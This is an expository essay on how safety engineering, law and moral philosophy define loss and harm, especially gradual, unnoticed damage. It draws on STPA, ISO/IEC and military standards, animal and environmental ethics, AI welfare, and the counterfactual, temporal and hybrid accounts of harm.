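# Loss and harm when the damage is gradual and the affected person may not notice it

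## What does "loss" mean in safety engineering?

Safety engineering tries to keep aircraft, power stations, medical devices and other complex systems from doing unacceptable damage. Engineers begin with a list of losses, meaning the outcomes they want to prevent, and work back to the design. This method suits damage that happens at a known moment and that the victim knows about, such as a crash or a burn. It fits less easily when someone loses an ability or a conviction over ten years without noticing, and may by the end not want it back. Philosophers, epidemiologists and judges have had to decide what counts as harm in such cases. Engineers have had less reason to, but their definition of a loss is a clear place to start because it is explicit and comes with a procedure for finding losses.

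In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow in a crosswind. It touched down softly and a little later than usual, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as they always had, and with little runway left they commanded high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forward instead, and it hit a highway embankment.

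Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell this story in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding out how a system could cause losses. They conclude that no component of the aircraft failed and that the fault lay in how the designers had put the system together. An engineer listing the losses would therefore write down what people stood to lose, not "faulty switch", and leave the causes for later. The entries that fit from the handbook's sample list are loss of life or injury to people, damage to the aircraft, damage to objects outside it, loss of the transport mission and loss of customer satisfaction.

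### From values to losses

Leveson and Thomas write that "a loss involves something of value to stakeholders". Stakeholders are those with something at stake in a system, such as its users, operators, customers or bystanders. The definition lists death, property damage, pollution, a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a leak of sensitive information as examples, then adds "any other loss that is unacceptable to the stakeholders". Stakeholders therefore decide what counts as a loss, so it matters little that the definition uses the word "loss" and is, strictly read, circular.

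To draw up the list of losses, analysts first identify the stakeholders, who then say what they value and what their goals are, for example human life, a fleet of usable aircraft or a supply of electricity. The analysts turn each value or goal into a loss, such as loss of life, loss of aircraft or loss of power generation. As rules of thumb, Leveson and Thomas say that a loss may go on the list if it is unacceptable to any one stakeholder, that an entry should not name a component or a cause such as "human error", and that analysts should record whatever they deliberately leave out. Stakeholders can also rank the losses. Leveson and Thomas accept that in practice the list may come from management, government regulations or customers, which is a narrower group than "any stakeholder".

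A loss in this sense need not involve an injury. It can be a loss of transport. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when the car ferries of coastal Washington state came to a standstill because a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and nobody could get the cars ashore until enough tow trucks arrived.

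*Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) includes a worked example about a pump that delivers opioids to hospital patients for pain relief. The patient's death or serious injury is first on the list of losses, which also includes unrelieved pain, disclosure of patient records, and harm to the hospital's finances or reputation. The definition allows less tangible losses, such as creativity or autonomy, if a stakeholder values them.

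### Hazards and the system boundary

Losses often depend on things outside engineers' control, so engineers cannot prevent them directly and work on hazards instead. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions.

Leveson and Thomas explain the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear power plant. Suppose the plant releases radioactive material, the wind carries it towards a nearby city, and people die. The release, the wind and the city's location all contribute to the deaths. Engineers cannot control the wind and may not control where the city is, but they can control the release. The release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. The analyst draws the system boundary between the system and its environment, and the handbook advises putting the parts that the designers have some control over inside it. On the Moscow runway, the embankment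 lay outside the boundary, and the hazard was an aircraft leaving the runway.

A hazard does not always lead to a loss, since the wind may carry a toxic cloud away from every town. Not every risky state is a hazard, either. An aircraft in flight can crash, but aircraft are built to fly, so "aircraft in flight" is not listed as a hazard. Which states count as hazards depends on what the stakeholders value, so some may look odd at first. Thomas lists a shutdown of the nuclear plant as a hazard, even though it may be the best thing for the neighbours after a fault, because the plant then generates no power and loss of generation is one of the listed losses.

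With these terms in place, the whole of STPA takes four steps:

1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis, which means the losses, the system and its boundary, the hazards, and the constraints that would prevent those hazards.
2. They model the system as a control structure, a set of feedback loops in which people or software issue commands and receive information about the results.
3. They examine each command to see how giving it, withholding it or mistiming it could lead to a loss.
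4. They write scenarios that explain why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

Leveson and Thomas point out that the second and third steps are the same whether the concern is safety, privacy or security. Analysts judge what matters in the first step, when they list the losses. Those judgements shape the rest of the work because analysts link each hazard to the losses it can cause, and each constraint to its hazards. They may add hazards later, but each new hazard must also be linked to a listed loss. If nobody lists a loss, the engineers have no reason to write a constraint or run a test that would prevent it.

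The method still applies to a wide range of fields now that it is a formal standard. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) covers defence contracts as well as healthcare research and online maps, where the controlled process consists purely of data.

### Narrower definitions in the standards

Other safety engineers define harm much more narrowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people", or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm.

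This definition has widened over time. A note on safety in ISO/IEC's 1990 edition mentioned risks to "persons and property" but not the environment. The 1999 wording, which survives in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), included the environment but specified "physical injury". In 2014, ISO/IEC dropped "physical", which leaves more room for psychological injury, and added a note that safety aspects can extend to long-term health consequences. The guide therefore covers slow damage as long as it is damage to health. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025.

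The US military uses the word "mishap", which the Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines as an event or series of events that results in "unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property", or environmental damage. This definition is much narrower than STPA's definition of a loss. Thomas writes in his tutorial that accident, mishap and loss are the same thing, which is true of STPA's vocabulary but not of the Department of Defense's. The table applies each definition's wording to the same events.

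| Event | Loss (Leveson and Thomas) | Harm (ISO/IEC) | Mishap (Department of Defense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies when an aircraft overruns the runway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A system pollutes a river in the course of planned operation | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a special clause |
| A pump leaves a patient in pain | Yes | Only if the pain counts as damage to health | Only if the pain counts as injury |
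| A patient's records leak | Yes | No | No |
| Disabled cars bring a ferry system to a halt | Yes | No | No |

The special clause covers environmental damage from planned events. The main definition would not cover pollution from a system working exactly as its operators intended, because there has been no accident in the ordinary sense. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012) explains that adding the clause let environmental specialists use the standard to assess their own risks. The clause is a small precedent for counting damage that no single event causes. It does not mention planned effects on people, although the main definition includes occupational illness, which often builds up over years.

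The Department of Defense also grades mishaps by severity. The top category covers mishaps that cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a monetary loss of at least $10 million. The bottom category covers injuries that cause no lost workday, minimal environmental damage and monetary losses under $100,000. A gradual change in someone's character would receive a grade only if it showed up as an illness, a missed day at work or a financial loss. With formal approval, a military programme may use its own version of the table, but it must derive that version from the standard one. The standard itself may change. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical working group found 62 gaps in the standard.

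### Loss, harm and wrong

Moral philosophers use "harm" more broadly than ISO/IEC. For them, a harm makes someone worse off in a way that matters morally, though they disagree about what "worse off" should be measured against. A wrong violates what one owes to someone, whether or not it also harms them. A nurse who reads a patient's file out of curiosity wrongs the patient even if this has no consequences for the patient. The bearer of a loss or harm is the person, animal, ecosystem or other thing it happens to.

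Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Whether a person counts as worse off can depend on the baseline, which is the state we compare their condition with. For example, a patient whose pump delivers too little opioid after an operation is worse off than she would be with the right dose, but better off than she would be with no pump.

Engineering losses and harms overlap only partly. A company that loses its reputation after a scandal has suffered a loss in the engineers' sense, though the change may not make anyone's life worse in a way that matters morally. A person may also be worse off although neither they nor anyone else objects. On most accounts of harm, the lack of an objection does not settle whether that person has been harmed. In the STPA procedure, it almost settles whether the outcome counts as a loss, because an outcome is listed only when some stakeholder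 finds it unacceptable.

### What the procedure takes for granted

The procedure assumes that the stakeholder can speak, notices the loss, and keeps the same values while it happens. These assumptions are reasonable for crashes and explosions, but in each of the cases that follow at least one of them fails, and sometimes all three do.

Asking stakeholders what they value works only with those who can answer, which excludes forests, horses and infants. Engineers rely on proxies for them. Leveson and Thomas's sample list of losses includes environmental loss, which people have to raise on the environment's behalf. The Department of Defense requires a "user representative", a command or agency that must agree before a programme accepts any risk graded Serious or High. Except when new equipment is being fielded, this is the body responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to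 the risk. A proxy is better than no representation, but it can only report what it believes the affected party's interests are, and it may have interests of its own.

Whether anyone notices the damage is a separate problem. The patient with the underdosing pump knows that something is wrong because she is in pain, but much slow damage gives no such signal, and the standards rely heavily on signals. ISO/IEC explain "safe" as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", so a product can be safe in their sense while posing a hazard that nobody has recognised. They do tell drafters to allow for vulnerable consumers, who often cannot understand a hazard, but drafters sometimes miss the hazard too. Once a system is in service, the Department of Defense uses mishap reports and user feedback, which both depend on somebody noticing. It also tells programmes to use occupational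 health data, which can reveal what workers overlook, but only for conditions that someone has thought to measure.

The assumption about values is the least visible of the three. Leveson and Thomas have the stakeholders identify their losses before any analysis begins. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society" and call for a review of the tolerable level as technology and knowledge advance. Both approaches can work when values change for outside reasons, since the stakeholders can meet again and amend the list, but they work badly when the system under analysis changes the values. Someone who slowly gives up a commitment and comes to approve of the change would have listed giving it up as a loss at the start but not at the end. The three-step procedure allows either list, so which one is used depends on when the analyst asks.

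## Can intangible and non-human things be lost in the same sense?

The handbook's sample losses include intangible things, such as a mission, a reputation and sensitive information. Some of these losses are as easy to recognize as a wrecked aircraft. For example, Leveson and Thomas list a satellite being unable to collect scientific data as a hazard and link it to one loss, the mission. Everyone involved can agree on whether the data arrived, so it hardly matters that a mission is not a physical object.

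A reputation is harder to check because it consists of other people's opinions. A hospital can lose its good name among local doctors months before its managers find out. When someone copies a patient's file, the hospital still has the file and the patient still knows what is in it, but she has lost control over who else knows, and she may never find out. Engineers who count such a leak of sensitive information as a loss therefore already accept that a person can lose something without noticing.

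A loss can fit the method even if it is intangible and unnoticed. Entries such as "loss of autonomy" are harder because it is often unclear what the person would lose and how a system could take it away.

### Losses in three AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to systems that use machine learning. Their guideline is called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), and they developed it through three case studies:

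- A Dutch hospital was developing an algorithm to estimate a preterm infant's risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that appears after the first week of life. The algorithm would alert clinicians before they suspected anything, and they would decide what to do.
- Researchers in Canada were developing an algorithm to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, without a person approving each dose.
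- Artists were using text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture, to make storyboards for videos.

Rismani and colleagues sort the losses into three classes. Safety-critical losses, the traditional kind, are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses arise when a system works less well than people expect, costs someone money, or damages their reputation. Sociotechnical losses are harms to people or groups that fit neither of the other classes.

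| System | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Death or injury of the infants | Time, the physician's reputation | Patient privacy |
| Automated insulin | Death or injury of the patient | Efficiency, money | Quality of life, meaning comfort and autonomy |
| Storyboarding | None listed | Efficiency, quality, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

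The guideline also gives "loss of sense of identity" as an example of a sociotechnical loss, which comes close to the slow changes of character that the handbook's list leaves out. But none of the three case studies lists it. The artists said they valued preserving their "reputation/identity", but only reputation was listed as a loss. In the insulin study, the analysts noted that family caregivers want to protect their own mental health, but none of the study's four losses covers it. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since Rismani and colleagues recommend four to six losses and no more than ten. They also warn that losing something a stakeholder values is not always a problem, but they give no rule for telling when it is.

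An analysis can list an intangible loss without looking for its causes. For the insulin pump in operation, Rismani and colleagues name two hazards, a dose that is too large and a dose that is too small, and link both to all four losses. A pump that always delivered the right dose would avoid both hazards, but after ten years with it, a patient might no longer know how to manage her own glucose. The analysis does not consider whether this would be a loss of autonomy or, as she might see it, a relief. Rismani and colleagues report that none of the unsafe actions they found in this part of the study related directly to social or ethical risks.

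The storyboarding study treats creativity the same way. The hazards it links to creativity include poor training data, images that do not match the prompt, and an artist who cannot finish the video. In all of these, the tool hinders the artist. None covers an artist whose visual imagination weakens over years of using a tool that works well.

Rismani and colleagues claim that an explicit list of losses makes omissions visible, so that others can challenge them. They do not claim that their guideline forces analysts to be exhaustive. The missing entry for caregivers supports their claim, because anyone who compares the values with the losses can spot it.

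### Values violated without notice

Rismani and colleagues write that a loss occurs when a stakeholder's value is "disregarded or violated". They present this as the standard STPA definition, but the handbook defines a loss as an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Some outcomes count as losses under one definition but not the other.

Suppose the sepsis team forgets to anonymise the infants' records before using them as training data, and no outsider ever opens the file. The team has violated the infants' privacy at a definite moment, so this is a loss under PHASE's wording even if nobody notices. Under the handbook's wording, it is a loss only if some stakeholder finds it unacceptable. Many philosophers would say the team has wronged the infants, but would disagree about whether it has harmed them.

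Suppose that lightning destroys the hospital's servers. Patients and staff lose a great deal, but nobody has disregarded their values. The handbook's wording easily covers this case, while PHASE's wording fits only if "violated" just means "damaged". The paper's accompanying guideline avoids the problem by going back to losing something stakeholders value.

The sepsis study also lists the infants as stakeholders. They cannot say what they value, and the study drew on published articles and conversations with people building the system. Adults can safely assume that an infant has an interest in surviving. Privacy is less clear, because a newborn does not value it, although at twenty she may care a great deal about who has read her records. If she can lose privacy now, a living thing can lose something it does not yet value. That makes it harder to exclude animals and plants merely because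 they cannot state their values.

### Losses to people and losses to the thing itself

The handbook's sample entries include "environmental loss", which can mean a loss to people who value the environment or a loss to the animals living in it. When a factory poisons a river, anglers lose their catch and a water company has to pay for treatment. The trout also die, which looks like a loss to the trout whether or not anyone wanted to catch them. If nobody values a stretch of river, STPA's definition leaves out whatever happens to the trout in it.

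To say that the trout or the river itself loses something, we need a test for what can bear a loss. Philosophers usually discuss this as a question of moral standing, which means counting morally for one's own sake. Kenneth Goodpaster's *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) separates whether something counts at all from how much it counts. A mosquito might count and still matter very little compared with a child who could catch malaria.

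Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being has interests only if it is sentient, meaning that it can suffer or enjoy things. A boy who kicks a stone along a road does not harm it, because nothing he does could matter to the stone. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked because kicking hurts it.

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan asked whether an animal is "the subject of a life", meaning that it has beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and some sense of its own future, and that its life can go well or badly for it regardless of its use to others. He thought that normal mammals over a year old clearly qualify. He argued that being the subject of a life is sufficient for moral standing, but did not claim that it is necessary. He also argued that harm includes deprivation as well as pain, so an animal can be worse off without suffering.

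Goodpaster thought sentience was too narrow a test. Organisms probably evolved the ability to feel pain because it helped them survive, and he found it odd to protect that ability but not the life it serves. Trees do not feel anything, as far as we know, but they need water and repair their wounds. He concluded that being alive is enough to count morally. Paul Taylor argued similarly in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own, because we can say what helps or damages it without mentioning anyone else's interests.

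Critics can accept that drought is bad for a tree and still deny that anyone owes the tree anything, since a car also "needs" oil. Taylor answered that the car's purposes, unlike the tree's, come from the people who built it. He accepted that having a good of one's own does not by itself create a moral claim, and he argued separately for respecting living things. Someone who finds those arguments weak can still use his account to describe damage to a tree, but not to show that the damage matters morally.

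### An animal, a river and an AI system

A calf kept alone in a warm pen with plenty of food may seem content if she has never lived in a herd. By Singer's test, she is able to lose something. On a view based only on how she feels, she has lost something if life in a herd would have contained more enjoyment or less distress. On Regan's view, she may have lost company and freedom even if she never misses them. Taylor would compare her life with a flourishing life for an animal of her kind. All three agree that the calf can lose something, but they disagree about whether an oyster can. In 1975 Singer drew the line somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster. An oyster does not meet Regan's condition, but Taylor's test includes it.

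A river is a harder case because flowing water has no feelings, desires or life cycle. Singer's and Regan's tests cover only some of the animals that live in and around it. Taylor's covers every plant and animal there, but he held that the good of a community depends on the good of its members. On these accounts, the river itself cannot lose anything, though its inhabitants can.

Aldo Leopold's *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) offers a way to count a river as something that can be harmed. Leopold judged actions by their effects on the integrity, stability and beauty of the whole community of soils, waters, plants and animals. Tom Regan called this kind of view "environmental fascism" because it could justify sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole. Rivers also flood, silt up and change course without human help, so someone has to decide which changes are for the worse. In 2017 New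 Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and created an office to act on its behalf, but that office still has to work out what is good for the river.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", meaning roughly that they pursue goals of their own in a sophisticated way. It argues that either property might be enough for moral standing. Consciousness is close to Singer's test, while robust agency resembles part of Regan's but does not require feelings. A test based on being alive would exclude AI systems, at least as they are built now.

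It is difficult to find out whether an AI system has either property. A chatbot's claim to be in distress is weak evidence, because the chatbot has learned from a vast amount of human writing about distress. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) instead derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checked existing systems for them. It found no strong candidates, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let some of them end persistently abusive conversations. It called this a precaution with little downside and said it was highly uncertain about the models' moral status. That seems a reasonable way to treat a possible bearer. It would be much harder to say what an AI system loses when its developer retrains it, because nobody has established whether its earlier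 character is a suitable baseline.

### Damage to nature in European law

Lawmakers have defined damage to nature without settling this question. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/CE* (2004), known as the Environmental Liability Directive, makes polluters pay to prevent and repair environmental damage. It defines damage as a measurable adverse change in a natural resource, or a measurable impairment of a service that the resource provides to the public or to another natural resource. A wetland that shelters fish therefore provides a service even if no one visits it.

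For protected species and habitats, the damage must have significant adverse effects on their conservation status. Authorities judge this against a "baseline condition", the condition that would have existed without the damage, which they estimate from the best information available. For example, a river might contain 1,000 protected mussels, which disease alone would have reduced to 900 by next year. If a chemical spill leaves only 600 by then, the spill caused a loss of 300 mussels relative to the baseline, although the population has fallen by 400.

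The European Union's criteria for significance include measurable data such as the number of individuals, their density and the area they cover. Authorities also consider how well the species or habitat can regenerate. Because a surveyor can count the mussels that remain, the assessment does not depend on the animals being aware of the harm or on anglers noticing it.

The Directive works less well for slow damage from many sources. Authorities need not treat a decline as significant if it is smaller than the natural fluctuations normal for the species, so a small drop each year may never qualify. Pollution from many scattered sources counts only if authorities can link the damage to individual operators. If fifty farms each let a little fertiliser run into the same river, authorities may be unable to hold any of them liable. Measuring the change does not remove disagreement either. According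 to Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament's work, member states have applied the terms "environmental damage", "significant damage" and "baseline condition" differently.

The approach also depends on lawmakers having already chosen which species and habitats to protect. Ecologists know how to count mussels, and the law already protects mussels of that kind. A hazard analyst who wants to treat a person's confidence or convictions in the same way has no comparable list of what to protect.

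### Is the concept of safety getting too broad?

Some people worry that if engineers add autonomy, creativity and identity to their lists, "safety" will end up meaning everything good. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the word has already expanded a long way in discussions of AI. The paper borrows "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm.

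Haslam described concepts as creeping vertically when they expand to include milder cases, and horizontally when they expand to include new kinds of case. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The term later expanded vertically to include acts that were unintentional or happened only once, and horizontally to include bullying among adults at work, shunning and online abuse.

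Fearnley and Habli compare current uses of "AI safety" with an older definition from safety science, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find horizontal creep because the term now also covers systemic injustice, such as biased hiring algorithms, and existential risks, such as an uncontrollable AI causing human extinction. They find vertical creep because researchers and regulators now consider emotional wellbeing, whereas safety engineers used to consider only severe psychological injury. One reason they give is concern for vulnerable users, who may be seriously affected by something most people would find mild.

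They think broader definitions encourage developers to consider more kinds of risk, including how those risks interact. Such definitions could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "harm" no longer has an obvious meaning, developers have to say which harms they considered, why those harms matter, and for whom they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

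Broadening the concept of safety contributes to conflict between groups of researchers who want the field to concentrate on different things. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine that the US agency that protects workers from physical harm also had to prevent discrimination and help laid-off workers. A vague concept can also hide trade-offs between safety and other goals, and it makes it easier for companies to present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they ask people to be explicit about what they mean by safety.

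Fearnley and Habli's historical baseline is less stable than they suggest. ISO/IEC's definition of harm, for instance, was already widening before today's chatbots existed. They do allow for causes other than AI, and describe environmental harm as a more recent concern within safety science.

Gradual damage is also hard to place on the vertical scale. An effect may be too small to notice in any one week but add up to a serious change over ten years. So whether including it counts as creep towards milder harms depends on how long we measure it for.

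For STPA, the objection is mainly practical. New entries fit its open-ended definition of loss, but they take time and attention, and an analyst who can list only ten losses has to leave something out.

### A four-part test for intangible losses

A natural reply to the worry about vagueness is to accept an intangible loss only if the analyst can state who or what bears it, what valued thing the bearer loses, what the baseline is, and what observable sign would show that the loss had happened. The bearer doesn't have to be able to see the sign. For example, a surveyor can count mussels, and an auditor can find out who has opened a patient's file.

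*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) adapts STPA to check whether AI systems meet ethical principles, using a system that shortlists job applicants as a case study. For transparency, it lists eight losses, including "loss of documentation" about the training data and loss of the ability to explain a decision to all users. The documentation entry is easy to check but does not identify who suffers the loss. It also has a baseline problem, because a company that never wrote the documents has not lost them. The matching hazard is that someone failed to obtain the required documentation, which is almost the same as the loss.

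Under this test, Zhou and Chen would have to ask who is worse off when the documents are missing. One such person is an applicant who cannot find out why the system rejected her. She is easy to overlook in their scheme of seven stakeholder groups, because their "AI users" are the people who rely on the system to make decisions, and they leave the general public out of their model of how stakeholders depend on one another.

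The table shows how an analyst might apply the test to this and other cases. Except in the spill case, the baselines and signs are illustrations and do not come from the studies.

| Possible loss | Bearer | Valued thing | Baseline | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency in hiring | The rejected applicant | Being able to understand and challenge the decision | A decision with a clear explanation | Applicants cannot say why the system rejected them |
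| Autonomy with an insulin pump | The patient | Being able to manage her own condition | Her ability before she had the pump | She cannot manage safely for a day without it |
| Diversity of images | Unclear: artists, viewers or the people depicted | A wide range of styles and subjects | Images that artists made without the tool | Images become more alike |
| Chemical spill in a river | The mussels, or people who value them | Survival, or a healthy river | The population expected without the spill | A lower count |
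| Retraining an AI system | The system, if it has moral standing | Unknown | Disputed | None agreed |

The diversity entry shows why it is worth asking who bears a loss. Each artist may be happy with a better storyboard while storyboards in general become more alike. No artist has to be worse off for that to happen, so the analyst would have to name a group that is, such as viewers, or explain how a culture can bear a loss. Rismani and colleagues specify that they mean diversity "in generated image", but they don't specify who is worse off when it declines.

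Passing the test does not show that a loss matters morally. A company's reputation passes easily, and a long list of trivial annoyances might too, so analysts would still have to rank the entries. The test also leaves open whether an oyster or an AI system can be a bearer. An analyst can write either name in the first column, but she needs an argument like Singer's or Taylor's to defend the choice.

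A different risk is that people tend to manage whatever sign they choose to measure. If the insulin team tracked autonomy by counting how often patients overrode the pump, it could raise the count by making overrides easier, without improving patients' understanding of their condition. Using several signs would help, as would checking occasionally whether they still reflect what the patient stands to lose.

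The requirement for an observable sign is also the part most likely to exclude real losses. A loss may be occurring that nobody yet knows how to detect, and this is more likely with an intangible loss than with a broken wing. Dropping the entry would treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing is wrong. It would be better to keep the entry, mark the sign as missing, and record that the analysis does not cover the loss, as the handbook advises for losses that analysts leave out. Engineers could not yet write a useful test for it, but a later team would know that somebody had considered it.

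## What turns a change for the worse into a harm?

An analyst applying the four-part test has to choose a baseline for each possible loss, and that choice often determines whether there is a loss at all. Philosophers who disagree about the definition of harm mostly disagree about which baseline to use.

Two invented cases show how much depends on how we define harm. Ruth and Tom take jobs at the same warehouse. Suppose we can score their well-being from 0 to 100, where a life above 50 is on balance good for the person living it. Whether effects that nobody feels can lower such a score is a separate dispute. Ruth has arthritis, and over ten years her score falls from 70 to 60. Being around her workmates slows the fall, and without the job her score would have dropped to 58. Tom's score rises from 70 to 72, but without the job he would have trained as a nurse and reached 80. Did the job harm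 either of them?

### The main accounts

On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Formally, an event e is overall harmful for a subject S if and only if e leaves S worse off than S would be in the closest possible world without e (Hanna 2016, *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*). The closest possible world is the way things could have gone without e that differs least from what actually happened. Ruth's 60 is better than 58, so the job benefited her by 2 points. Tom's 72 is worse than 80, so the job harmed him by 8.

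The best argument for the counterfactual account is that it separates an event's effects from everything else happening at the time. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* describes a patient whose disease is making him feel worse and worse. Treatment slows the decline but does not stop it. He is worse off after the treatment than before, yet the treatment clearly helped. Ruth's job is like this treatment. Medical researchers avoid confusing a treatment's effect with the disease's by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and the counterfactual account makes the same comparison for one person.

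On the temporal account, a person suffers a harm if and only if she is worse off at a time t1 than she was at an earlier time t0. Ruth has therefore suffered a harm of 10 points and Tom has suffered none. The account is attractive because someone could have measured both of Ruth's scores, whereas nobody can observe the 58 she would have scored without the job. But if we use the account to judge an event by whether it leaves the person worse off than before, we blame the job for the arthritis.

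The temporal account also fails where there is no earlier state. In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) imagines a woman who takes a medication before she becomes pregnant, which causes her son to be born with a painful condition. He was never better off, but he seems to have suffered a harm. A non-comparative account can explain this because it holds that someone suffers a harm if and only if he is in a bad state, which Unruh takes to mean negative well-being. On this account neither Ruth nor Tom has suffered a harm, since both are well above 50.

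Seana Shiffrin, a prominent defender of the non-comparative view, thinks an account of harm should explain why our reasons not to harm people seem stronger than our reasons to benefit them. In her version of the view, a harm is a condition "sufficiently antithetical or foreign to one" to cause a substantial clash or a severe gulf between that condition and one's will (quoted in Rabenberg 2015, *Harm*). We can't tell from the scores whether Ruth's condition is a harm in this sense, because they don't measure what she wants.

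Rabenberg objects to Shiffrin's view because mice can suffer harm although they probably have no will. He also discusses a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. She is not badly off, but her new condition presumably clashes with her ambitions, so Shiffrin could still count it as a harm. Rabenberg then supposes that the injury also gave her average ambitions. Her condition no longer clashes with them, but he thinks she has plainly suffered a harm. A slow change in someone's values could remove the clash in the same way.

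Causal accounts begin with the idea that to harm is to cause something. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends a version with a historical baseline, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. The arthritis caused Ruth's fall and the job did not, so the job did not harm her. It did not harm Tom either, because he is better off than before. Like the temporal account, this account uses an observable starting point, but it does not attribute the effects of the disease to the job.

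Immerman objects to this kind of account with an example of a near accident. Someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and the pedestrian skins her knee. The push makes her worse off than she was a moment earlier, but it saves her life, and Immerman thinks it does not harm her all things considered. Zhou can partly agree, because the historical account is about *pro tanto* harm, meaning harm in some respect. The push is bad for her knee, and a separate calculation would show that it is good for her overall.

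Unruh's hybrid account combines two of these views. A person suffers a harm if and only if she is worse off than she was at an earlier time or has negative well-being. The first condition covers an exceptional athlete who takes a drug that lowers her ability but leaves her well above average, and the second covers the baby. Unruh distinguishes suffering a harm from harming someone. Ruth has suffered a harm, but her employer harmed her only if the job stands in the right causal relation to it, which it doesn't. The job prevented a benefit to Tom. Unruh thinks people often call that a harm because preventing a benefit is often wrong, as when someone intercepts a birthday present in the post.

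| Account | Ruth: 70 to 60, otherwise 58 | Tom: 70 to 72, otherwise 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | No harm; the job benefits her by 2 | The job harms him by 8 |
| Temporal | She suffers a harm of 10 | No harm |
| Non-comparative, with 50 as the threshold | No harm | No harm |
| Non-comparative, Shiffrin's version | Harm only if her condition clashes with her will | Harm only if his condition clashes with his will |
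| Causal, with a historical baseline | The arthritis harms her; the job does not | No harm |
| Hybrid | She suffers a harm that the job did not cause | No harm; he misses a benefit |

Only the counterfactual account implies, from the scores alone, that Tom was harmed. A complaints procedure would also be less likely to catch his case than any of the others, since nothing in his life has got worse. Anyone who wants to count slow losses of this kind as harms therefore has a strong reason to defend the counterfactual account, but it has two well-known problems.

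### A replaceable influence and a missing benefit

Carla lives in a town where a company opens an amusement arcade. She starts playing the slot machines, and over ten years debt and worry bring her well-being down from 70 to 60. If the company had not opened the arcade, a rival would have opened one like it on the same site, and Carla would still have ended up at 60. With no arcade at all, she would have stayed at 70. On the counterfactual account, the company's arcade did not harm her, because she would have been just as badly off if the company had not opened it.

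Philosophers call this the preemption problem. One event brings about something bad and so prevents another event that would have been as bad or worse. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack seems harmful regardless of the cannonball. The problem is easier to overlook when the damage is gradual, because the other cause never appears and may exist only in a business plan.

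The omission problem is that too many failures to benefit someone seem to count as harms under the counterfactual account. Bradley imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have loved them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so Batman seems to have harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. Tom's case would be similar if the job did not stand in his way and his manager considered paying for his nursing course but decided against it. He would be 8 points below where he could have been, but it sounds odd to say that she harmed him.

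Bradley thought both problems very serious and found the rivals to the counterfactual account no better. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, quotes the conclusion of Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012): "The best course of action is to avoid appealing to the notion of harm" in moral theorizing.

If we followed Bradley and stopped using the concept of harm, a doctor could still say that Ruth is in pain, that her score has fallen by 10, and that it would have fallen by 12 without the job. But we would have to rewrite the many moral and legal rules that specifically forbid harm.

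### Hanna and Feit on preemption

Hanna replies that overall harm is only one kind of harm. An event is pro tanto harmful if it is bad for someone in itself, brings about something bad for them, or prevents something good. Life-saving surgery benefits the patient overall, but it is pro tanto harmful because it is invasive, and that harm is a reason to look for a less invasive treatment. The heart attack was pro tanto harmful to Batman because it hurt. Hanna accepts that it was not harmful overall, unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. If Batman had known he was about to die either way, he would have had little reason to care which one killed him.

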